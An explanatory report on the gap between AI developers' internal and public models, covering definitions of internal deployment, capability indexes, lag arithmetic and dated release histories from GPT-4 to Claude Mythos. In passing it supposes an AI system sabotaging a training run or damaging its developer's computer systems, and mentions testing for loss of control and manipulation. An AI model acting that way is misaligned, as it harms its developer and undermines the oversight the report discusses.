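# How far AI developers' internal models run ahead of their public releases

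## What is an internal model, and how does it become a public release?

An internal model is an AI model that its developer's staff can use but the public cannot. Every commercial language model begins as one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model, test it, use it internally, and then either offer some version of it to customers or keep it for themselves. At any given moment, the best model in the world is probably one that outsiders cannot use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the most advanced systems "will first exist internal to the AI company developing them". Two quantities describe an internal model's lead over the best public one: the calendar lag, in months, and the capability gap, the difference in measured ability on the same date.

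Users judge what AI can do, and plan their work and purchases, by the public models alone. Rival companies set their pace partly by what they think a competitor has developed, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that news of a competitor moving computing power to internal use could push others to speed up their own research. Independent researchers cannot test a model without access to it. Governments also have to deal with harm that a model can do before its release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse one, and that safety tests timed to a public launch come too late for either.

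Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and any customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. A closed model is not necessarily internal, since most of the best-known chatbots run on closed models that anyone can use.

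### From training to release

Developers and the data workers they hire first collect raw data, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pre-training, which takes large amounts of computing power, the model processes this data and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and tasks so that it follows instructions, behaves like an assistant and refuses some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), which describes these stages, notes that in practice they often overlap and repeat.

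Developers save copies of the model as training goes on. Engineers usually call a saved copy a checkpoint; Anthropic calls it a snapshot.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the later stages well, because Anthropic described them in its April 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. Besides the ordinary snapshots, Anthropic had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which it used in some tests for dangerous abilities. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff received the first early version on 24 February 2026.

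Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for its skill in cyberattacks, its usefulness for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its capacity for manipulation, and the risk of people losing control of it. Anthropic's own testing had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company chose a limited release, which is not a standard step, and gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting it on general sale.

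General release, meaning access for any customer, came with a successor model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the new model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. Everyone got access to Claude Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, programs that screen requests for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity, biology, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). When a classifier detects such a topic, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Before the launch, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations, and both staff and outsiders tried to make the model misbehave, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios for *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

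Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. In cybersecurity, the public gained little, because Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 with the classifiers on. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but different safeguards, and it scores far higher on tests such as writing working exploits. A capability gap can therefore remain after a general release, because the safeguards limit what each customer can do with the model.

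### Why "finished" has no single date

Release delay is the time from when a developer finishes a model to its general release. The finish date is hard to determine because employees sometimes use a model while the company is still changing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects passages from system cards that describe internal use before launch. Anthropic wrote that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 "throughout late-stage training" for provisional use and evaluation, and that uptake broadened over time. OpenAI mentioned internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5.

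Mythos Preview shows how this affects any measurement of the delay. Staff had a useful early version from 24 February, and partners received the model in April. Counting from 24 February overstates the delay for the released version, which did not yet exist then. Counting from the final snapshot gives a shorter delay but leaves out weeks in which staff already had something close to the released version. Neither count is wrong, but a comparison between two models is fair only if both counts start from the same kind of event.

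The public version can also change after launch. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed the safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models, so that an Opus model now answers them.

Some internal systems may have no distinct versions that can be dated. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that companies keep public products stable because customers depend on them, but have no such reason to keep an internal system stable. Companies can keep fine-tuning it on their own data and connecting it to other internal tools. Kwon and Casper argue from incentives and do not measure how often any company's internal systems change. Their argument does fit the Opus 4.6 case, in which staff used several successive snapshots before the public got one.

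Kwon and Casper also note that internal and public use can differ in more than the weights. Employees may use helpful-only versions, and they may let a system read the company's private code, modify experimental software or launch training runs, which no outside customer can do on the developer's servers. So an employee and a customer using the same weights on the same day may get quite different amounts of work out of them.

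### Four kinds of unreleased model

The most familiar kind of internal model is one on its way to release, such as the late snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. The developer intends to sell the model, staff use it while training and testing continue, and the public later receives the same model or a closely related one. Any lead this gives employees is temporary, although by launch they may already be using the next model.

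Developers have given only selected outside users access to other models, as with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. Outsiders can confirm that such a model exists and try it on real problems. The general public cannot use it, so it counts towards the gap.

Developers also build experimental models to test a method, such as a change in the training data or a new way of doing post-training. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company's August 2026 risk report included one called Model 1. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, with no wide use expected inside or outside the company. A model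 like that adds almost nothing to the capability gap between internal and public models, so the number of unreleased models a company has is a poor guide to the size of that gap.

Finally, a company may keep a model for internal work. Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that developers would use a growing number of systems only internally, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". For example, Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, which the same August report describes. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work (many-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools) and generating data. If a company never releases a model, the public has to wait for another public model to reach the same level.

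The categories overlap. Anthropic called Model 2 one of its exploratory versions, yet employees rely on it every day for ordinary work. A developer's intentions can also change, as the phrase "currently have plans" allows. Outsiders must rely on the developer's account of what a model is for.

### Which models count as internally deployed?

Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, rather than only testing it. Researchers disagree about whether the term applies only when nobody outside the company has access.

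Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but add that the system must be operational, performing tasks and producing value, which excludes tools still under construction. Pistillo records some variants. Meta reserves the term for models available only to its own personnel, while Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define internal models as those that only employees, and perhaps a few outside experts admitted by the company, can use. Pistillo treats internal deployment as an umbrella term, whether exclusive access is temporary or permanent and whether the work is in personnel, legal affairs or research.

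Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure. They include AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems on which the company builds and runs its models.

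Mythos Preview again shows the difference. From late February 2026, Anthropic's staff used it for their own work, while outsiders had access only for testing, if at all. It was then internally deployed under either definition, if we ignore the testers. In April the selected partners received it, and Anthropic's risk update from that month describes it as heavily used within the company for coding and data generation, and also available to certain customers in a limited release. Under a strict exclusive-access definition, it stopped being internally deployed the day those customers got it, even though nothing had changed for the engineers using it at Anthropic. It remained internally deployed under Charnock and colleagues' definition, and would have even after a general release.

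Conversely, suppose a company trains a model for its legal department and never lets anyone else use it. Stix and colleagues would call that internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues would not, because drafting contracts does not shape the company's AI research.

The case for the broader definition is that the main dangers of internal use do not depend on who else has the model. If an AI system sabotages a training run, it matters little whether customers can also use it. The case for requiring exclusivity is about visibility. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems do not generate the user reports, research papers and press coverage that public products do. Charnock and colleagues accept that models with exclusive or nearly exclusive access bring their own problems, such as how to judge their capabilities and what a thief could do with them. But they would like researchers to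 call these "unreleased models" and keep "internal deployment" for the work a model does. Under those definitions, Mythos Preview after April would be both an unreleased model and an internally deployed one.

It seems cleaner to separate access to a model from its use. The size of the gap depends on who has access, because a model that anyone can use cannot put its developer's staff ahead of the public. How much AI helps the developer's own research depends on use, and a released model can matter as much for that as a secret one.

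### The documents that reveal internal models

Developers publish system cards with major releases, so a model that is never released may never have one. Risk reports partly fill this gap. Companies publish them periodically to describe the risks of all their models, including, in some cases, models the public cannot use. Anthropic published its first in February 2026. Outsiders learned of Model 2 from the August edition and might not otherwise have known it existed.

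Such disclosures are still largely up to the company, although laws such as California's SB 53 now require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The disclosures also arrive late. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before its publication, and that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier.

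## How can the gap be measured from outside?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and can test it from that day on. But they rarely know when the company finished it, and they almost never know how good the company's best internal model is. So they have to infer the gap from partial evidence, and the answer depends on what they try to measure.

### The gap in ability and the lag in time

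Let C_int(t) stand for the ability of the best internal model on date t, and C_pub(t) for the ability of the best public model on the same date and the same scale. Then:

capability gap = C_int(t) − C_pub(t)

calendar lag = t − s, where s is the earliest date on which C_int reached the level of C_pub(t)

Researchers can calculate both for one company or for the whole industry, and the results may differ. If Anthropic has an unreleased model that is no better than one OpenAI already sells, Anthropic's staff are ahead of its customers but not of the public.

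If internal ability rises steadily, the gap is roughly the rate of progress times the lag. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag is worth about 3.5 points. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On that basis, a 3.5-point gap would mean that the internal model could complete tasks about 60% longer than the public one could.

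If progress speeds up, the same lag in months produces a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. If a company's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones both before and after that date, the gap would have grown from a little under 2 points to about 3.5.

### Why a two-month delay can mean a 3.5-month lag

Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one two months later. It finishes model A at month 0 and releases it at month 2. It finishes model B at month 3 and releases it at month 5.

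From month 2 to month 5, A is the best model the public can use. Counting from when the company finished it, A is two months old at the start of that period and five months old at the end, or 3.5 months old on average. Staff have nothing better than A until they get B at month 3, so they are ahead of the public for two of the three months.

The company's claim that it releases its models after two months and a critic's claim that the public is 3.5 months behind can both be true, because the first describes the delay and the second describes the average lag. The delay is the wait for one particular model. The lag also includes the time after a release when customers still have A and the next model is not out. If a new model comes every T months and each is delayed by d months, the average lag is d + T/2. The table shows the result for other schedules.

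| New model every | Release delay | Average calendar lag | Share of time staff have a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | two thirds |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months | all of it |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | one third |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | all of it |

A long lag doesn't prove that a company is hoarding models. If two companies each release their models two months after finishing them, but one finishes a model every six months and the other every month, the slower company has a longer average lag. Yet its staff have a newer model than the public only a third of the time.

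The example also shows that the rule "gap = rate × lag" is only approximate. If internal ability jumps every three months and stays flat in between, the best internal model is 1.5 months old on average, so the average gap is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 months of progress. If staff instead get a steady stream of improving snapshots, the gap is the full 3.5 months. Most companies are probably somewhere in between, since staff sometimes use several snapshots before a launch, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6.

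Outsiders can usually establish only a minimum lag from real cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and acknowledged that it did not match Claude Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. If that version was already better than Opus 4.7, Anthropic's lag on 16 April was at least 51 days. If only the version that partners received on 7 April was better, the minimum is nine days. In either case, the true lag could be longer because an earlier snapshot may already have been better than Opus 4.7.

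### How the indexes combine test scores

To calculate a gap, researchers need one scale for both models. A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) is a poor scale, because strong models soon get nearly everything right and developers do not all report the same benchmarks. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method that, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the basic formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

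score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%.

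A program starts with rough values for the abilities and difficulties and adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Epoch picks convenient reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

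The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true. Their fit predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An index with more coding tests would therefore make Anthropic's models look better.

Estimates are also least certain for the strongest models, which matter most here. Few benchmarks are hard enough to tell these models apart, and the S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite ability. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version of the index, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the treatment of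 perfect scores still affects the results. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, but outsiders cannot test most internal models. An internal model therefore has no ECI unless its developer publishes enough scores or lets outsiders test it.

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It applies the same basic method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. This lets the company put unreleased and released models on one scale, which is necessary for measuring the gap. However, outsiders cannot rerun the internal benchmarks, and only a few tests and models connect Anthropic's data to Epoch's. Scores on the two indexes are also not interchangeable.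 Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on the ECI and about 152.5 on the AECI.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Anthropic drew a trend line through the AECI scores of its best models over time, and Mythos Preview landed well above it. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from about a month after the announcement, estimates from the chart that the model was five to seven months ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes it as about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic also compared the pace of progress before and after a bend in the line. Depending on where it placed the bend, the later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

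Estimates of the lead were much smaller on Epoch's scale. Epoch had not published an official score, so *How good is Mythos?* ran Epoch's public code on the benchmark results in Anthropic's system card. The estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The analysis then swapped SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with many faulty problems, for the better-made SWE-bench Pro and added a few other tests, which raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. On single benchmarks, the lead ranged from ten months on SWE-bench Verified to almost nothing on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

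Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's because coding and agentic skills are the ones a model needs to speed up AI research.

But the choice of tests cannot fully explain the difference. *How good is Mythos?* also converted the AECI scores to Epoch's scale, using the models that have both. This kept Anthropic's data, and Mythos Preview still came out only 1.6 months ahead. The main difference was that the comparison line now ran through the best models from all companies. If 160.35 was one month ahead of the industry trend, the trend in April was at about 159, well above Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems to have been behind on this measure and then caught up, a possibility Todd also raises. Mythos Preview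 could therefore be a big jump for Anthropic but a fairly ordinary one for the industry.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic's first chart also set the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, a mistake the company corrected with Opus 4.7. The mistake rescaled every model in the same way, so it did not change how far Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's own line, but it made the scores look higher to anyone who compared them with Epoch's.

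The estimated lead also depends on how models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models from general release but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement on 7 April, because nobody could buy it. Customers first got a model of that class two months later, on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. Counting from that date would eliminate the whole lead in the ECI estimates. Counting from first internal use in February would make the lead look longer, at least if the early version was as good as the final one.

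The capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was large even if Mythos Preview was close to the industry trend. The ECI estimates put Mythos Preview 5 to 6 points above Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model on 7 April. At 14 points a year, that is around five months of progress.

Later results support a one-off jump more than a lasting change of pace. In June, Anthropic recalculated the whole index and gave Mythos Preview 158.91 and Claude Mythos 5 161.29. The 95% intervals were about 7 and 8 points wide, so the difference between the two is uncertain. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, while the publicly available Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on it. For a couple of months, then, Anthropic's restricted models followed a higher trend line than its public models.

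Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a narrower index, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. About a month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had found a lead of less than one month in cybersecurity. Epoch explains that some of the first comparisons used an early snapshot of the model, and that several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the top models. The early snapshot had failed every time the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. The April version broke all the way through in three of ten attempts.

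The number of months Mythos Preview was ahead depends on what it is compared with, which tests are used and the date from which the lead is measured. For general ability against the whole industry, one to two months seems the best estimate. For writing software exploits, seven months is better supported.

### Which evidence is most reliable?

Dated company documents are the best evidence that a model existed and that staff were using it by a certain day, because outsiders can hold a company to a named model, a date and a score. Some statements also go against the company's interest. At the launch of Opus 4.7, Anthropic told customers that it had a better model, although the remark also advertised that model, Mythos.

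The weakness of these documents is that the company chooses which models, tests and dates to include. It may want to look impressive to investors, safe to regulators and unremarkable to competitors. A document can give readers the wrong impression even if every sentence in it is true. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

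Outside evaluations are better evidence than company documents of how good a model is, because the evaluator has less to gain from a particular result. They rank just below company documents here because evaluators usually depend on the company for access and dates. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and used a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, which is good evidence of a gap but doesn't measure it in months.

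Such tests tend to underestimate an internal model's abilities, because evaluators may get an early version, too little time or too few hard tasks. One outside group asked Mythos Preview to rediscover the ideas behind an unpublished piece of machine learning research. The model found four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound because the testers had so little time.

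Deeper access only partly solves the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was able to tell readers about the redactions. It also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A company has most reason to hide whatever makes its internal models better, so the missing evidence may well be what would show the largest gap.

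A demonstration can be very strong evidence that an ability exists, because outsiders can check a published proof or program without trusting the company. But companies show their successes, and they may use far more computing power, more attempts or better tools than a customer gets. OpenAI presented impressive results for its o3 model months before general release. Comparing such results with an ordinary chatbot session measures the combined effect of the model and the extra resources. A fair comparison gives the public model the same tools, computing power and number of attempts.

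The same budget can mean the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or the same amount of money. The AI Security Institute gave each model the same number of tokens, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that GPT-5.5 cost four to five times less per token than Mythos Preview, so it could have used several times as many tokens for the same money. The number of attempts matters too. The early Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack, in three of ten tries. This was a smaller advance than it may seem, because Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best try.

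Leaks are less reliable than anything a company shows in public. Even when a leaked document is genuine, readers often cannot tell which version of the model it describes, how the company ran the tests, or whether plans have changed since. Leaks probably exaggerate the gap overall, because people rarely leak that a company has nothing special. They become much more useful if the company later confirms a date or a name.

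Staff remarks are the weakest evidence. Employees have used the models, but they may be excited, own shares in the company or judge from a few memorable successes. Formal surveys have some of the same problems. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, because of how Anthropic asked the questions, and because people find it hard to judge such things accurately. In a later survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that the number would fall if it discussed the question further with respondents. It also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

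## How long have past models waited before release?

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. In 2026, the public waited three and a half months for a model of the same class as one Anthropic's staff were already using. Companies seem to release models sooner than they did in 2022 and 2023, though many dates are missing from the record.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

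OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT on an older and much weaker model. Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pre-training to its release on 14 March 2023 (*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, 2026).

OpenAI kept refining the model during those seven months. In a launch-day passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI wrote that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", partly with lessons from tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. In August 2022, staff therefore had only a rougher version of the GPT-4 that was later released. Some outsiders also used a version of GPT-4 before its release, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to selected testers in February 2023.

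Anthropic had an early version of its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back. NDTV reported that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained in a 2026 podcast that releasing it before ChatGPT could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. According to *What is Anthropic’s Claude and what is it capable of?*, an AI safety Q&A page, Anthropic considered a public release in spring 2022. Other accounts date the decision to the summer.

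Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude* (2023). The delay was therefore ten to twelve months if the model was ready in spring 2022, and seven to nine if it was ready that summer. The release date is a little uncertain because The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* also describes two versions of the assistant but calls access a closed beta.

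The two delays were similar in length but had different causes. OpenAI spent most of its seven months working on GPT-4, while Anthropic chose to wait for at least part of its delay. Amodei's account also makes Anthropic look good, although the company did lose its chance to be first.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

The longest delay people commonly cite is for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, by which time a system called Q* existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1.

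Ten months is a better estimate of the method's age than of the model's release delay. Q* was an early form of the idea, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how good it was in November 2023 or when the company finished the released version of o1. The method may also be older, since it is known only to have existed by November 2023. Still, OpenAI's staff knew that this kind of training worked most of a year before most outsiders did. Buck and Anders consider this one of the few technical secrets that mattered for safety.

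OpenAI presented test results for o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and made the model generally available on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. According to *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024), the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the day of the announcement that safety testing was only starting. Safety researchers could apply that day to try a smaller version, o3-mini, with a preview of o3 to follow at an unspecified date. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before it could present test results, so the full delay was somewhat longer than 117 days.

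*Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, published by the ARC Prize foundation, reports OpenAI's confirmation that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had shown in December. ARC Prize had tested the earlier version on ARC-AGI, its test of abstract puzzles. That version scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The public version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, The Decoder reported.

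Part of that drop comes from computing power, since the December version had used close to the maximum. But OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model had a different architecture. The 117 days are therefore the gap between two different models with the same name, and the released one still scored below OpenAI's December result on this test.

### Ordinary releases in 2025 and 2026

For more recent models, launch dates are easy to find, but dates of first internal use are not. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's test scores, gives 5 February 2026 as the release date of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say when its staff began using the earlier snapshots, and OpenAI did not say when its staff began using GPT-5.5, which came out in April. Nearly 200 outside partners also had early access to GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

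Google sometimes releases a model to the public before it considers the model finished. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and declared it stable in June. If we measured the delay from the stable version to the first public release, it would be negative.

Claude Mythos Preview is the exception, because Anthropic published both the date it was first widely used internally and the date it was announced. Partners got the model 42 days after staff first had it, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, after 105 days.

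OpenAI also began with a limited release for GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) says the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI planned to release the models to everyone "in the coming weeks".

The table lists these dates. "Inferred" marks a date based on evidence other than a developer's direct statement, and "unclear" means that only the order of events is known.

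| Model | Finished or first used by staff | Announced | Released to some | Released to all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training finished) | 14 March 2023 | February 2023, in Bing | 14 March 2023 | Buck and Anders; Willison |
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 (inferred) | By 14 March 2023 | Closed beta, by March 2023 (inferred) | 14 March 2023 | NDTV; The Decoder; Willison |
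| o1 | Method by November 2023 (inferred); model unclear | September 2024 | Unclear | September 2024, as a preview | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | By 20 December 2024 (inferred) | 20 December 2024 | After the announcement, to safety researchers | 16 April 2025, in a changed version | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late-stage training, date unclear | 5 February 2026 | Unclear | 5 February 2026 | *Over eight months of progress in two* |
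| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; same class on 9 June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unclear | 16 April 2026 | Unclear | 16 April 2026 | Axios |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release, date unclear | April 2026 | Before release, to nearly 200 partners | By 24 April 2026 (inferred) | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | Anthropic |
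| GPT-5.6 | Unclear | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Planned for the following weeks | OpenAI |

### Are staff six months ahead, or hardly at all?

Buck and Anders think the gap between internal and public models is now shorter than the six months or so that people who follow AI closely often assume. They argue that OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because it had a large lead, and that competitors have since closed most of that lead. A company that waits now risks losing customers to a rival, so companies "tend to publicly deploy their models fairly quickly" after training and testing. On this view, employees learn what new models can do only slightly earlier than everyone else.

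Buck and Anders also give a figure of 2.5 months, which comes from a thought experiment and is not an estimate of the delay. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that reveals what Buck would otherwise learn n months from now. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5, and the company employees Buck asked gave a similar answer.

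That figure covers much more than new models. Buck thinks the most valuable private information is how companies train models to be safe and what problems they run into, and ranks early knowledge of capabilities second. Buck also starts out unusually well informed, often hearing information and gossip from researchers at these companies. An outsider without those contacts would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further ahead.

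The dated cases support Buck and Anders more on when outsiders learn about a model than on when they can use one. They say Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results about a month after staff began to use it. The interval was actually six weeks, which is still short. Outsiders could read about the model from 7 April but could not use anything similar until 9 June. The April date may be the important one for someone forecasting AI progress, but only the June date matters to a programmer who wants to work faster.

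The six-month assumption fits the older cases better. GPT-4 and the first Claude both took more than six months to reach release, and o3 took at least four. Six months looks too long for 2026, though because of missing dates it can't be ruled out for every model. There is also indirect evidence against the assumption from 2025, when OpenAI engineers reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's public coding tool. They would have had little reason to use it if their own models had been six months better at coding. However, Anthropic may have been ahead of OpenAI in coding, in which case OpenAI's internal models could still have been well ahead of its public ones.

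A company can be months ahead in one skill but not overall. Some experimental models, for example, win mathematics contests but are awkward for everyday work. This may explain why people who point to the most impressive internal results estimate a larger lead than people who ask what staff use every day.

An informal estimate from September 2026 puts the delay at two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a newly pre-trained one. Updates plausibly take less time because the developer already knows the underlying model and has safeguards for it. But none of the 2026 updates in the table has a known start date, so the shorter range remains untested. Mythos Preview reached its partners within the estimated one to three months, while Fable 5 took about three and a half months to reach the public.

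The pace of releases is another check on these figures. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted the flagship releases of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There were 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. On average, each company therefore released a flagship model about every 7 months in 2024, every 3.5 months in 2025 and every 1.8 months in early 2026.

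The average calendar lag is the delay before release plus half the time between new models. At the pace of early 2026, half the time between models is only about 0.9 months, so a delay of two to six weeks would mean an average lag of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 months, and a delay of one to three months would mean 1.9 to 3.9 months. For the average lag to reach six months, the average company would have to hold each model for about five months. That is possible, since a company can release a model every few weeks even if each one has waited for months, but it would be hard to reconcile with the competition that Buck and Anders describe.

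### Did delays shorten after 2023?

Delays seem to have shortened. The public waited about seven months for GPT-4, four months for o3, and three and a half months for a Mythos-class model, which Anthropic deliberately delayed. Ordinary models probably arrived faster.

The wait before release has shortened by less than the difference between these figures, because they are counted from different events. The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pre-training. The 105 days for the Mythos class start when staff received an early version, after some post-training and a safety review. Anthropic must have finished pre-training Mythos Preview before 24 February, perhaps weeks before, so counting from that point would give a figure closer to GPT-4's. The count for o3 starts even later, at the public announcement.

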